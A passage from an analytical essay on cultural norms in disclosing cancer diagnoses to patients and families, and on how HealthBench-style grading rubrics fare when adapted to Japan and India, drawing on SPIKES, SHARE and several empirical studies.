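A patient may also leave decisions to relatives but still want to be informed. The clearest evidence is *To Tell or Not to Tell* (Ghoshal, Salins and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 250 patients and 250 relatives who cared for patients at a cancer hospital in India. Asked how knowing the future course of the illness would affect decisions, 53% of the patients said it would make no difference because the family made all the decisions. Yet 87% of the patients wanted full information about that course. Many of them seem to have accepted that relatives would choose the treatment and still wanted to know what was coming. A criterion would fail these patients if it assumed that anyone who leaves decisions to relatives also prefers not to be informed.

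### What relatives want and what patients want

The same survey found large gaps between the two groups.

| Preferred that the patient have full information about | Patients | Relatives |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the illness | 81.2% | 34.0% |
| Its seriousness | 87.2% | 26.8% |
| Side effects of treatment | 92.8% | 65.2% |
| Expected length of survival | 72.8% | 8.8% |

Relatives were much more willing to share practical details than the diagnosis. At least 31% wanted the patient to have full information about side effects but not about the name of the illness, so a patient might know that a drug would make her vomit but not that she was taking it for cancer.

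The real gap could be smaller. Fewer than half of the people the researchers approached took part, and some families prevented patients from joining, probably because those patients didn't know their diagnosis. The researchers also tried to recruit patients and relatives from different families, so the figures don't show how often a son misjudges his own mother. Sons were the main caregivers for 41.6% of the patients, so the son's position is common.

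Interviews in Beijing and Tianjin suggest that the gap between patients and caregivers comes at least partly from the role itself. Li, Walker and Nie (2025), in *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice in Two Megacities*, spoke with 13 patients, 14 family caregivers and 9 health professionals. Most considered the family-centered approach better for patients when they thought as caregivers, but most wanted the information and a chance to decide when they imagined themselves as the patient. The gap could also reflect other differences between the two groups. The caregivers in India, for example, were 12 years younger on average.

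In the interviews, one doctor also described seating the patient out of earshot while talking to the family. Patients said doctors normally didn't answer even direct questions if relatives had asked for secrecy. Participants said the harms included delayed treatment and a feeling of abandonment. But only patients who already knew their diagnosis could take part, so the study couldn't include anyone who was content not to know.

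Evidence from Taiwan also counts against a general right of relatives to decide. Despite their own results in Tehran, Montazeri and colleagues cite a study of terminally ill Taiwanese cancer patients whose data did not support the claims that Asian patients want different information or that relatives have a legitimate right to decide for them.

The Korean evidence gives more support to involving families in this way. In the palliative care survey that Hira and colleagues reviewed, South Korea's doctors were the ones who favored telling the family first. Among the groups surveyed in Los Angeles, Korean Americans were the only one in which most people wanted relatives to decide about life support. But neither survey asked patients in South Korea what they wanted, and the doctors' answers could reflect pressure from families.

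Fan could reply that patients' preferences don't settle the matter because, if what is good for a patient is objective, the patient can be wrong about it. But relatives can also be wrong about what is good for the patient. The claim that the family knows best needs evidence that families judge well, and Li and colleagues found that people changed their minds when they switched roles, which gives some reason to doubt it.

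### Laws on telling relatives

Most legal systems give relatives some role. Fan and Tao, in *Consent to Medical Treatment*, compare the United States, Hong Kong and mainland China and find that families have some authority in all three, though the roles of patients, families and doctors differ greatly. One important difference is the legal basis for telling a relative about the patient's condition.

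In the United States and Britain, whether doctors may tell the family usually depends on the patient's permission. The federal privacy rule lets an American hospital share relevant information with a relative involved in a patient's care if the patient agrees, does not object when given the chance, or appears from the circumstances not to object. Under British guidance, doctors should find out whom the patient wants informed, but should not use confidentiality as a reason to refuse to listen to a worried relative. A British doctor could therefore hear the son's concerns without telling him anything. A hospital in either country that told the son first, without asking his mother, would have to justify that decision.

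In China, the doctor's judgment matters more. Article 1219 of the Civil Code, which took effect in 2021, has much the same exception as the law on medical practitioners. The exception combines two of the four practices, since the relatives who receive the information also approve the treatment. But the law as written doesn't give the son a veto, because a relative's objection alone doesn't make it "inappropriate" to tell the patient.

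Li, Walker and Nie report in *Because this is my body* (2026) that, in practice, Chinese families commonly have the final say when a patient is critically or terminally ill, even if the patient is fully competent. Studies from 2007 and 2008, which the same researchers cite in their 2025 article, found that relatives signed 49% to 70% of consent forms and patients signed 23% to 30%. Those figures predate the Civil Code, and some of the patients may have been too ill to sign. *Improving Chinese patients’ autonomy in medical decision-making through policy frameworks* calls for a move from "strong" to "weak" familism, in which relatives assist the patient rather than intervene.

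Other Chinese-speaking societies have different rules. In Hong Kong, a competent patient must understand and consent to treatment herself. A case discussion from the Chinese University of Hong Kong concludes that she cannot delegate consent for an operation to her family, although doctors may withhold some information out of respect for her, provided they don't lie. Even a patient who sincerely wants her son to decide must therefore learn enough to consent. Taiwan's Patient Right to Autonomy Act lets doctors inform relatives unless the patient objects, but doesn't let relatives obstruct the patient's choice. *On Taiwan Patient Right to Autonomy Act* argues that families can help patients exercise their autonomy. A rubric labeled "Chinese" would therefore need to specify which of these places it covers.

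A relative's veto can also keep the patient from getting treatment. SBH, a New York hospital, describes a case much like the running example, in which a son doesn't want his mother to know her diagnosis. The oncologist will not treat her without her informed consent, so the son's request would keep her from care that might prolong her life. The hospital also warns against forcing Western principles on a family with different customs. But respecting those customs doesn't remove the need for consent, so someone has to find out what the mother wants.

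### When the relative is the user

In a hospital, the son makes his request to his mother's doctor, who can listen to him and then go and talk to her. When he writes to a chatbot, he is the user, and the model has only his description of his mother. The model can't speak to her alone, notice that she looks frightened, or ask whom she trusts.

The model can ask the son, and HealthBench rewards asking for missing context. But "Would she want to know?" invites him to answer with his own preference, so it is better to ask what she has said or done. He may remember whether she wanted the truth about an earlier illness, or whether she has ever asked someone else to handle medical matters. He already expects her to bring up the scan, which suggests she hasn't left everything to her family, though she might only want reassurance.

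The son's request also defines the task. A physician writing criteria for the conversation will naturally think about what would help the son, who has asked for words to use with his mother and a way to persuade her doctors. If a criterion rewards following the user's instructions, an answer that helps with the concealment earns the points. A criterion such as "respects the user's autonomy" has the same problem, because the user is deciding about someone else's life. User ratings would make the problem worse, since the son can mark an answer as unhelpful but his mother will never see it.

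Conversations written by AI models may not prepare a chatbot to deal with a third person either. In *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations*, Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write consultations set in India and compared them with real and simulated ones. Although the instructions asked for an Indian setting, the consultations drifted toward American patterns of interaction. Some of the doctors called patients "brother" or "sister", occasionally using the wrong word for the patient's gender. The instructions allowed only two speakers, a doctor and a patient, so the relative whom Rao's Indian doctor would take aside was absent. The study concerned note-taking software for doctors, but a chatbot trained on such conversations would learn to sound family-oriented but not how to deal with a patient's relatives.

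Separating the four practices makes the son's request easier to answer. He can be in the room when his mother hears the news, ask her doctors to go slowly, and arrange for someone to stay with her afterward, without having a veto. An answer could also warn him that keeping the diagnosis from her may leave someone else to choose her treatment, or prevent her from getting any. He didn't ask for this warning and may not want it. How accurate it is depends on local law and hospital practice, which a physician writing the criterion can check.

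The mother could also type the words from her scan report into the same chatbot. Her conversation would not include any request from her son, and the chatbot would probably explain what the words mean.

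## Paternalism, shared decisions and protocols for bad news

Suppose the mother learns her diagnosis and asks about chemotherapy, which might give her a few more months but would make her ill for much of that time. One doctor books the first session without asking her. Another tells her about the extra months but leaves out the side effects, so she agrees. A third describes both, tells her "I think you should have it", and accepts her answer if she refuses.

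Booking the session without asking is paternalistic because it overrides the patient's choice. Leaving out the side effects is also paternalistic because it steers her choice with facts the doctor selected to get a yes. "I think you should have it" is a firm recommendation, but the patient still decides. A doctor's tone doesn't reliably show which of these is happening, since a doctor can steer a patient gently or make a recommendation that sounds like an order.

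### Four models of the doctor's role

*Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) describes four ideals that differ mainly in what they assume about a patient's values. The Council of Europe's *IV. Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship* calls the paper influential.

| Model | The patient's values are | The doctor's job | Autonomy means |
|---|---|---|---|
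| Paternalistic | Objective, and shared with the doctor | Promote her well-being, whatever she currently prefers | Agreeing, now or later, with the doctor's decision |
| Informative | Fixed and known to her | Give her the facts and carry out her choice | Control over her care |
| Interpretive | Unclear or in conflict | Help her work out what she wants, then carry it out | Understanding herself |
| Deliberative | Open to change through discussion | Argue for the health-related values most worth having, then carry out her choice | Moral development |

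Every model gives autonomy some role, so a criterion such as "respects the patient's autonomy" can be read in at least four ways within American bioethics, even without counting Fan's argument about East Asian families.

The paper applies the models to a 43-year-old woman with early breast cancer who recently divorced and went back to work. Studies at the time had conflicting results on whether chemotherapy would help her live longer. The paternalistic doctor recommends it, tells her that a few hard months are worth the possible extra years, and doesn't mention the studies that found no survival benefit. The informative doctor reports the evidence on both sides and recommends nothing. The interpretive doctor talks with her about her wishes, suggests that radiation fits her life but months of chemotherapy do not, and asks, "Do I understand you?" The deliberative doctor advises her to join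 a clinical trial, partly because it would help other women.

Some common rubric criteria would score these four doctors very differently.

| Criterion | Paternalistic | Informative | Interpretive | Deliberative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers options, with the evidence for and against each | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elicits the patient's preferences | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Makes a clear recommendation | Yes | No | Tentatively | Yes |
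| Avoids telling the patient what to value | No | Yes | Yes | No |

"Offers options" is enough for the informative model, in which the patient already knows what she wants and lacks only facts. "Elicits preferences" fits the interpretive model, in which she needs help working out what she wants. A rubric with both of these and the last criterion would give full marks only to the interpretive doctor. If the last criterion were replaced with "makes a clear recommendation", the deliberative doctor would score highest. All of these criteria sound like ordinary good practice, so a physician writing a rubric could easily choose a model without meaning to.

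A rubric criterion such as "supports shared decision-making" doesn't avoid the problem. In the usual version of shared decision-making, the doctor contributes facts and the patient contributes values. Emanuel and Emanuel argue that this is the informative model by another name.

They prefer the deliberative model. They think autonomy includes reflecting on one's wishes and sometimes changing them, and that this reflection often needs someone to argue with. They also point out that we expect doctors to urge smokers to quit, not just give them the facts. The main objection is that doctors have no special knowledge of how health should rank against everything else in a patient's life, so her care would depend on the values of whichever doctor she saw. They reply that patients already choose doctors partly for their values, and switch when they disagree.

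That reply is weaker for a chatbot, because the mother can ask friends which oncologist pushes treatment hardest but can't easily find out which values a rubric rewarded. Their case also appeals explicitly to the Western tradition, and all four of their models describe a relationship between two people, with no role for the son.

The paper considers different models appropriate in different situations. It accepts paternalism in emergencies, when waiting for consent could cause irreversible harm. It suggests the interpretive model for a 65-year-old woman who had decided against more chemotherapy for leukemia, then relapsed a few months before the birth of her first grandchild. It allows the informative model in a walk-in center, where the doctor meets patients only once and can't get to know their values. Many chatbot conversations resemble a walk-in visit. This is a reason for a chatbot to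 be cautious about telling people what to value, although it can at least ask them a few questions first.

### SPIKES, step by step

Doctors had turned ideals like these into checklists long before anyone used rubrics to train AI. The best-known one for breaking bad news is SPIKES, a six-step protocol that Baile, Buckman and colleagues (2000) developed at cancer centers in Texas and Toronto.

- Setting: The doctor finds a private place, sits down and silences the pager. Relatives attend if the patient wants them there. If there are many, she picks one or two.
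- Perception: The doctor asks what she already understands, for example why she thinks she had the scan.
- Invitation: The doctor asks how much she wants to know, and can do this when ordering the tests. If she doesn't want details, the doctor offers to answer questions later or to talk to a relative or friend.
- Knowledge: The doctor warns her that bad news is coming, then gives it in plain words and small pieces, and checks that she has understood. The doctor avoids phrases like "There is nothing more we can do for you."
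- Emotions: The doctor watches for her reaction, works out what she is feeling and why, and responds to it, for example with "I wish the news were better."
- Strategy and summary: The doctor asks whether she is ready to discuss treatment. If so, they make a plan together.

The invitation step makes Freedman's idea of offering the truth routine. It allows the son to hear the news in his mother's place if she asks, but it gives him no veto over telling her. Baile and colleagues took this position from North American ethics and case law, under which doctors may not withhold information even if they suspect it will affect the patient badly. A hospital that adopts SPIKES in a country with different law also adopts that premise.

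The evidence for the protocol was thin when it appeared. Its developers acknowledged that they had not derived it completely from data and did not yet know whether patients would find it useful. Workshops made doctors more confident in most of the skills, but not significantly so in encouraging relatives to attend. Among cancer doctors surveyed at a 1998 American conference, about 58% said the hardest part of discussing bad news was being honest without taking away hope, and only 6.5% said it was involving family and friends. A protocol written for doctors in Shandong or Riyadh might have given relatives more space.

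SPIKES spread anyway. McCollom and Tsang (2026), in *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES*, report that the SPIKES article is still the most accessed in its journal, and list versions for emergency departments, dementia care, Germany and the Middle East. The protocol has also become a standard for judging doctors. *Sharing Unpleasant Health Information with Patients* examined how closely physicians at a hospital in Oman followed it. A doctor there who spoke to the family first would score badly on the invitation step whether or not the patient minded.

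The SPIKES steps have changed slightly over time. In McCollom and Tsang's version, the perception step includes finding out whether the patient and her relatives see the illness differently, and the invitation step allows for some patients' need to have a trusted person pass the news on. Two rubrics could therefore both award points for "follows SPIKES" but reward different behavior.

No version of the six steps deals with a relative who asks the doctor to keep quiet. The review *Communication in Cancer Care in Asia* describes ARCHES, a tool that doctors can use before SPIKES in this situation. The doctor acknowledges the request, builds a relationship with the family and looks for common ground. The doctor then explains the harm that secrecy can do and the need to honor the patient's preferences, supports the relatives emotionally, and works out a solution with them. ARCHES would be a good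 basis for criteria about the son's message because it has the doctor respond to his worry. But it also assumes that his mother has a right to know, so a physician who rejects that right would not accept it as a neutral procedure.

### What SHARE changed

*Development and preliminary evaluation of communication skills training program for oncologists* (Fujimori, Shirai and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-day workshop that Japanese researchers built from surveys of how Japanese cancer patients wanted to hear bad news. The result, called SHARE, has four parts: a supportive environment (S), how to deliver the news (H), additional information the patient wants (A), and reassurance and emotional support (RE).

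SHARE overlaps heavily with SPIKES, since both cover the setting, plain delivery and empathy. But SPIKES drew mainly on published advice and clinical experience, with little evidence about patients' wishes, whereas SHARE took its four headings from patients' answers. According to the Japanese Society for Palliative Medicine (JSPM), which helps run the workshops, SHARE training also differs in emphasis, stressing the last heading because it matters most to patients and is among the hardest skills for oncologists. SHARE has no separate heading for the patient's invitation. JSPM's *Communication Skills Training in Japan* explains that the lecture instead separates what most patients want, such as empathy and encouragement to ask questions, from what varies, such as discussing the prognosis, and teaches doctors to check what varies.

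There is some reason not to make disclosure depend entirely on the patient's invitation. *Agreement between patients’ and radiation oncologists’ cancer diagnosis and prognosis perceptions*, a Japanese study, found that many patients had not discussed their life expectancy but wanted to. Yet some patients did not want the responsibility of negotiating that discussion with their doctor. These patients may not welcome being asked "How much would you like to know?" and might prefer a doctor who raises the subject tactfully.

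SHARE adapts the manner of disclosure to Japan but still assumes that doctors will tell the patient. In its workshops, they practice telling a patient about advanced cancer, a recurrence, or the end of anticancer treatment. In *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, a study from an Islamic setting, most participants wanted the conversation to begin with "Allah's will", followed by a structured introduction to the disease. Very few wanted the news without an introduction. Participants still preferred the patient to be the first to hear it. Preferences about how bad news is delivered can vary separately from preferences about who should know, so a rubric needs different criteria for them.

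### The SHARE trial

SHARE has better evidence behind it than most bad-news training. *Effect of Communication Skills Training Program for Oncologists Based on Patient Preferences* (2014) reports a trial that randomly assigned 30 Japanese oncologists, 15 to the workshop and 15 to a control group. Before and after the workshop, every doctor told an actor playing a patient that she had incurable cancer. Two coders who did not know which doctors had trained scored videos of these conversations on 27 categories of behavior from SHARE. The researchers also gave questionnaires to 1,192 of the doctors' real patients. Stovall (2015) reviews the design in *Oncology Communication Skills Training*.

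The table compares the trained group's results with the control group's. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect.

| Outcome | Trained group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' emotional support | Better | 0.011 |
| Doctors' supportive environment | Better | 0.002 |
| Doctors' delivery of information | Better | 0.001 |
| Doctors' confidence | Higher | 0.001 |
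| Patients' depression | Lower | 0.027 |
| Patients' trust in the doctor | Higher | 0.009 |
| Patients' overall distress | Lower, borderline | 0.05 |
| Patients' anxiety | No significant difference | |
| Patients' satisfaction | No significant difference | |

The doctors learned SHARE and the coders then scored them on it, so the doctors' higher scores are not surprising. A model trained on a rubric also tends to do better on that rubric. The patients' answers are a more useful test because the patients weren't using the checklist. Patients of the trained doctors reported less depression and more trust, but they were no more satisfied with their doctors' communication.

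Only 30 of 153 eligible oncologists took part in the trial, and those who volunteered may have been unusually willing to change. With 15 doctors per group, a few gifted communicators could affect the result. Stovall also reports a criticism that the researchers recruited all eligible patients rather than only those about to receive bad news, and people who have just heard good news are likely to feel better. Most importantly for anyone writing local criteria, the control group had no workshop. The trial is fairly good evidence that SHARE training is better than none, but it can't show that SHARE worked because it was Japanese, since nobody compared it with SPIKES.

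### From Taiwanese workshops to machine scoring

Taiwan adopted SHARE as a family-centered method for Asian countries. *Effectiveness of Japanese SHARE model in improving Taiwanese healthcare personnel's preference* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) tested it on 257 health workers, who filled in a questionnaire about how they preferred to tell patients the truth. Their average score rose from 263.8 before the workshop to 281.8 immediately afterward. This is a large change, but there was no control group, and the participants had just spent a day or two learning which answers the trainers favored. Tang and colleagues recommend that later studies survey patients and families, and follow up after a longer interval. The study shows that the workshop can change what Taiwanese staff endorse, but it is still unknown whether their patients benefit.

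Researchers are now also using SHARE in automatic scoring. *Development and Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Cancer Truth-Telling Classification Model* (Tang, 2025) describes an AI model that classifies truth-telling conversations, developed from transcribed videos of 99 Taiwanese nurse practitioners role-playing in SHARE workshops. The model is meant for training nurses, but a similar program could score a chatbot's words against SHARE, and a developer could use that score as a reward. Preferences collected from Japanese patients would then have passed through a Japanese workshop, a Taiwanese one and a classifier before reaching the chatbot. Someone would have to check at each stage that the preferences still fit the patients.

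### How researchers code conversations

Researchers who study how doctors talk usually break a conversation into small units and label each one. The Roter Interaction Analysis System sorts what doctors and patients say into task-oriented talk ("How long have you had the pain?") and socioemotional talk ("That must be frightening"). Researchers can then count each kind and compare doctors, hospitals or countries. The Four Habits Coding Scheme is closer to a rubric because it includes a view of what a good consultation is. It assesses how well a doctor opens the visit, elicits the patient's perspective, shows empathy and closes the visit.

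Codes like these make conversations comparable but leave a lot out. Shailya and colleagues argue that existing schemes don't adequately capture cultural differences in who controls the conversation, how the speakers share it and how patients respond. Coding statements by type also wouldn't show that the Japanese doctor was giving false medical information when telling a woman with gall bladder cancer that she had a gallstone. When the Russian-speaking father in Oregon answered, "Doctor, we want to do what is best," a coder could mark agreement without knowing whose wish it was. A transcript of the consultation also won't include what the doctor told a relative in the corridor beforehand.

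### Consultations in India and the United States

A September 2026 study by Shailya and colleagues compared real, simulated and synthetic (AI-generated) visits to measure some of what the older codes miss. The real visits were in Telugu, a language of southern India, and came from one provider's private collection. Clinicians acted out the Indian simulated visits with colleagues who played the patients. The two American simulated sets consisted of visits that experts role-played and dialogues that health professionals wrote from clinical notes. The researchers sampled 150 conversations from each existing dataset and generated 160 new ones in each of English, Hindi and Telugu.

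Some measures were counts, such as the number of words each speaker used. For others, GPT-5.1 labeled each turn in the conversation. A doctor's turn was directive if it gave an instruction or asked a closed question without offering a reason, as in "Take this twice a day." A discussive turn gave reasons or invited discussion, and an empathetic one acknowledged the patient's feelings.

| Conversations | Doctor's words per patient word | Doctor's turns that were directive | Patient's turns that agreed without a question | Patient's replies that went beyond the question | Interruptions by the doctor |
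|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian, real | 0.79 | 58% | 72% | 59% | 23% |
| Indian, simulated | 0.89 | 62% | 64% | 48% | 12% |
| American, written from notes | 2.06 | 20% | 18% | 24% | about 0% |
| American, role-played | 1.95 | 18% | 21% | 22% | about 0% |
| Synthetic, Hindi | 2.47 | 28% | 17% | 14% | about 0% |
| Synthetic, Telugu | 2.59 | 22% | 15% | 8% | about 0% |

The Indian patients talked more than their doctors and often volunteered details. But the doctors kept control with short, closed questions and interruptions, and the patients mostly agreed with them. In the American conversations, the doctors did about two thirds of the talking, and the patients questioned them more. So whether Indian patients "participate" more depends on whether one counts words or questions. A rubric that rewards patient participation would have the same ambiguity.

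The last two rows show how far the synthetic Indian visits drifted toward the American pattern. When the researchers left India out of the prompt and asked only for a consultation in Hindi, the doctor opened with a long welcome and reassurance. When one model wrote the whole conversation, 37% to 38% of the doctor's turns were directive, compared with 18% to 24% when separate models played doctor and patient.

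But "American" only partly describes the synthetic Indian doctors. They used empathetic language in about 40% of their turns, compared with 3% to 4% in the real and simulated Indian visits and 18% in the American dialogues written from notes. They also talked more, relative to their patients, than the American doctors did. The models seem to write doctors who are wordier and more soothing than those of either country. They also added a stereotype about women needing reassurance. In the synthetic Indian visits, women sought it more often than men by 14 percentage points, while in the real ones men sought it more.

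The comparison between countries is weaker than it looks in the table, because no real American visits were available. People who write or act out a consultation probably leave out interruptions, which were about twice as common in the real Indian visits as in the simulated ones. The zeros for interruptions in the United States may therefore reflect how the visits were scripted more than how real American visits go. The fairest comparison is between role-played visits in the two countries, where 62% of the Indian doctors' turns were directive, compared with 18% of the American doctors' turns. That gap is too large to dismiss, though the Indian actors all came from one company.

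The study has other limits. Two people checked the labels on only 30 conversations, although they agreed with GPT-5.1's labels fairly well. The main text names Gemini 3.7 Flash as the model that generated the synthetic visits, but an appendix names GPT-5.1. If the appendix is right, GPT-5.1 labeled conversations it had generated itself. All the visits were general outpatient appointments, and the researchers did not account for whether relatives were present. The results are good evidence about ordinary consultations but, at best, indirect evidence about breaking bad news.

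### Sound advice in a directive manner

A directive turn such as "Take this twice a day" isn't necessarily paternalistic, since it may be a recommendation that the patient is free to refuse. The doctor who left out the side effects of chemotherapy gave the mother a reason to agree, so under the same labels that turn would probably be discussive. A grader that penalizes directness to protect patients' choices could penalize the recommendation and reward the omission that steered the mother.

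It could also penalize good medicine. Suppose a woman in Hyderabad who is having chemotherapy writes at 11 p.m. that she has a fever, which can be the first sign of a life-threatening infection. A short answer reads, "Go to the emergency department now. Tell them you are on chemotherapy. Do not wait until morning." A longer answer includes sympathy, several possible causes, a question about what she would prefer to do, and a suggestion to call the clinic tomorrow if the fever continues. Suppose also that the rubric gives 6 points for sending her to the hospital immediately, 3 for acknowledging her worry, 2 for explaining the causes and 2 for asking about her preferences. The short answer scores 6/13, or 0.46, and the longer one 7/13, or 0.54. Training would favor the longer answer, which could kill her, even though the grader made no mistake and every criterion describes something patients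 often value.

A careful physician would give the hospital advice more points, and Emanuel and Emanuel would accept a commanding doctor in this emergency. The problem is harder to notice when less is at stake. In one of the simulated Indian visits, the doctor tells a patient with a headache that it could be stress or migraine, prescribes medicine for five days and asks her to come back. A chatbot that gave equally brief advice could lose points for empathy, explanation and discussing options. Someone reading only the total might conclude that the advice itself was worse. This risk follows from how rubrics add up points, and the India study did not test any graders for it.

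Removing criteria about manner would be a mistake too. The SHARE trial suggests that a doctor's manner can affect patients' depression and trust. Indian doctors are often directive, but that doesn't show that Indian patients like it. Shailya and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients in India complained that visits left too little time for explanation. Directiveness may come from crowded clinics, and there is less reason for a chatbot to copy it because a chatbot isn't short of time. Patients like the woman in Hyderabad are the right people to ask whether she would want more explanation once she is safely at the hospital, and the development of SHARE provides one example of how to ask them.

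## What tests of medical rubrics and trained models have found

Researchers in Japan and India have used HealthBench's rubrics to score answers meant for local patients, and some sound local advice lost points. Others have tested which values appear in models' answers to medical questions and whether models adapt to a patient's culture. Both kinds of study bear on whether a rubric can pass a physician's norms on to patients elsewhere, but most of the mismatches they found involve telephone numbers, prices and drugs.

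### HealthBench in Japanese

In 2025, Hisada and colleagues translated all 5,000 HealthBench conversations into Japanese, had GPT-4.1 answer them, and graded the answers against the original English criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 0.446, compared with 0.479 on the original conversations. Its accuracy score fell from 0.604 to 0.536, and its score for following instructions fell from 0.631 to 0.395. The researchers conclude that the model kept its core medical knowledge in Japanese, and that the grader applied the English criteria too literally to credit suitable Japanese answers. The answer that recommended tofu and natto instead of Greek yogurt fits this explanation. But they ran each test only once, and machine translation errors could also have lowered the scores.

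A low score can also be deserved. LLM-jp-3.1, a model developed in Japan, scored below zero overall (−0.062). When a user with sickle cell anemia asked about pain relief, it suggested acetaminophen and ibuprofen but gave no doses. It also left out danger signs such as chest pain and fever, which patients in Japan need to know about as much as patients elsewhere.

The researchers also used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge how well the material fits Japan. It rated 82.1% of the conversations as directly applicable, but only 39.1% of the rubric criteria. The paper concludes that over 60% of the criteria need changes or cannot be used.

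That conclusion overstates the problem. The counts behind the 39.1% add up to HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, not its 48,562 criteria, because Gemini was instructed to give each conversation's whole rubric one label. A rubric with ten criteria could therefore be labeled as needing changes because of one foreign hotline. Gemini put 3,044 rubrics in the two groups that did not fit as written. If each of them had one faulty criterion, only about 6% of all criteria would need attention.

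No Japanese physician checked Gemini's labels, and there is some reason to distrust them. In a later project, GPT-5.5 made a similar three-way judgment about how much work each rubric needed, and it matched a physician's on only 33 of 79 rubrics. Two physicians matched each other on only 43 of 80, so Japanese doctors apparently often disagree about how well a rubric fits Japan.

### What changed when physicians adapted the rubrics

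That later project, JHealthBench-L, was released in November 2026. Hisada and colleagues had physicians adapt 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics. In 44 cases the conversation itself needed no change, so the researchers could grade the same answers with both the adapted rubric and one that was only translated.

The verdict flipped on 17.7% of the criteria whose wording had changed. It also flipped on 7.3% of the criteria that were identical in both versions, because graders are not perfectly consistent. Rewording therefore accounts for roughly ten percentage points of the 17.7%. The rate was 25.5% for criteria that needed substantial changes to make sense in Japan.

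The ranking of the 18 models barely changed, so a hospital looking for the best model would have reached much the same answer with either rubric. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.817. The average score rose by only 0.027, partly because gains and losses on individual criteria canceled out.

Stable rankings are less reassuring for training, where a single criterion can decide which answer the model learns from. In the chest-pain case, every answer failed the requirement to give Brazilian emergency numbers, so a model would learn nothing from that criterion. But if only some answers gave the aspirin advice that the translated rubric also required, training would push the model toward giving it, even though the Japanese physicians had removed that requirement.

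Such false penalties seem to have been common. Adapting the rubrics cut the penalty rate on Japan-specific criteria by 7.1 percentage points. The strongest commercial models gained the most. Claude Opus 5.5's score, for example, rose from 0.535 to 0.613, while that of the small model Qwen3-8B fell from 0.338 to 0.317. A translated rubric may therefore lower scores most for the models that know the most about local medicine.

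Few of the changes concerned how to talk to patients. Of the 335 criteria in the adapted rubrics that two language models classified as specific to Japan, 282 fall under accuracy or completeness and only eight under communication. This may be because Japanese and foreign physicians want much the same manner from a chatbot. But the model that drafted the changes was also instructed to preserve what each criterion was meant to test. If a criterion rewarded telling a patient her diagnosis, the adapted version would still reward that and might add the name of a Japanese hospital department, though physicians could still have objected to the criterion.

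More than a third of the problems that the project corrected were faults in the original rubrics, and one of these looks like a dispute about paternalism. A breastfeeding mother who takes sertraline, an antidepressant, asks when to take her dose so that she feels less groggy. Several physicians' criteria had ended up in one rubric:

- An answer loses 10 points if it suggests skipping or splitting a dose without advising her to consult her psychiatrist first.
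- It gains 7 points if it suggests skipping or splitting a dose when fatigue builds up.
- It loses 8 points if it says that changes to the schedule always require seeing a health professional first.

On these three criteria alone, an answer that tells her to skip a dose without asking anyone scores −3, and one that tells her always to see a professional first scores −8, so training would favor the first. The Japanese physicians had a good factual reason for changing the reward of 7 to a penalty of 10, since stopping an antidepressant without supervision risks withdrawal and relapse. But the original physicians also seem to have disagreed about how far a patient may manage her own medicine, and adding up their points hid this disagreement.

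### A chatbot for women in Mumbai

Dey, S and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, tested HealthBench on Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about sexual and reproductive health. The Myna Mahila Foundation, a women's health charity in Mumbai, built the chatbot for women in an underserved part of the city. The researchers gave Myna Bolo 330 questions from HealthBench, and it answered 244. It declined the rest mainly because they concerned places it had no information about or required specialist knowledge.

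The grader consistently scored the answers low, but the paper doesn't report the scores, so the size of the problem is unknown. Two of its authors, both native Hindi speakers with training in the field, then read the answers and judged many of them accurate and appropriate. Both were working with the charity that made the chatbot, and outsiders might have been less generous. The paper prints seven of the answers with the criteria they failed, so readers can judge for themselves.

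When a user asked about the law on breastfeeding in public, Myna Bolo answered that India has no law against it and suggested a shawl for privacy if she felt shy. It lost points for not mentioning that American law protects the practice. When another user asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, it recommended Indian fish such as rohu and katla. The criterion required a list of fish to avoid, including king mackerel, orange roughy and tilefish. The researchers object that these are largely examples from American markets. But a list of high-mercury fish to avoid would be useful in Mumbai too, if it named fish that people there buy, and Myna Bolo's answer did not include one.

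Two more criteria concerned money. One called for an answer about the cost of an intrauterine device to explain American insurance and prices that can reach $1,300 or more. Myna Bolo's answer was that government hospitals insert the device free and pharmacies sell it for 150 to 300 rupees. The other criterion called for the price of in vitro fertilization in America, Britain, Europe, Asia and Africa.

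The example closest to an ethical norm came from a woman whose period was almost two weeks late. Myna Bolo listed pregnancy among the possible causes and suggested a test "if there's a chance". The grader marked it down for not telling her to take a test if she was sexually active. Dey and colleagues defend the vaguer phrase because it doesn't assume she is having sex, which matters where sex before marriage is taboo. The two phrasings reflect different norms about how to speak to an unmarried woman.

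However, the mistake may have been the grader's rather than a flaw in the rubric. According to the paper's appendix, the criterion called for next steps "such as taking a pregnancy test if sexually active". Under HealthBench's grading instructions, an answer need not include every example that follows "such as", so Myna Bolo's answer seems to have met the criterion.

Two of the seven examples have little to do with culture. In one, a user wrote "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" The chatbot interpreted 48 as hours, but the rubric was written as if it were an age. In the other, a woman who had given birth two weeks earlier said she was crying every day and asked for medicine and home remedies. Myna Bolo told her that this was normal, suggested turmeric milk, meditation and chamomile tea, and advised seeing a doctor if the feelings didn't go away. The criterion called for examples of prescription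 drugs. The chatbot's makers had good reasons not to let it name drugs, but a more urgent referral would have been better advice in any country.

### How many of the mismatches are ethical?

The table sorts the main examples from Japan and India by what someone would need to know to correct them.

| What the rubric expected or rewarded | What suited the local user | Kind of mismatch |
|---|---|---|
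| Brazilian emergency numbers | Japan's 119 | Institutional |
| American or Russian suicide hotlines | A Japanese hotline | Institutional |
| American law on breastfeeding in public | Indian law | Institutional |
| American insurance and dollar prices | Free public hospitals and rupee prices | Institutional |
| Blood-pressure stages from American guidelines | Stages from Japanese guidelines | Factual and institutional |
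| Cottage cheese and Greek yogurt for protein | Tofu and natto | Factual |
| A list of high-mercury fish from American markets | A list of those sold in India | Factual |
| Advice on using clobetasol without supervision | A doctor's prescription | Institutional and normative |
| Both points and penalties for advising a skipped antidepressant dose | A penalty | Factual and normative |
| A pregnancy test "if sexually active" | A test "if there's a chance" | Normative |

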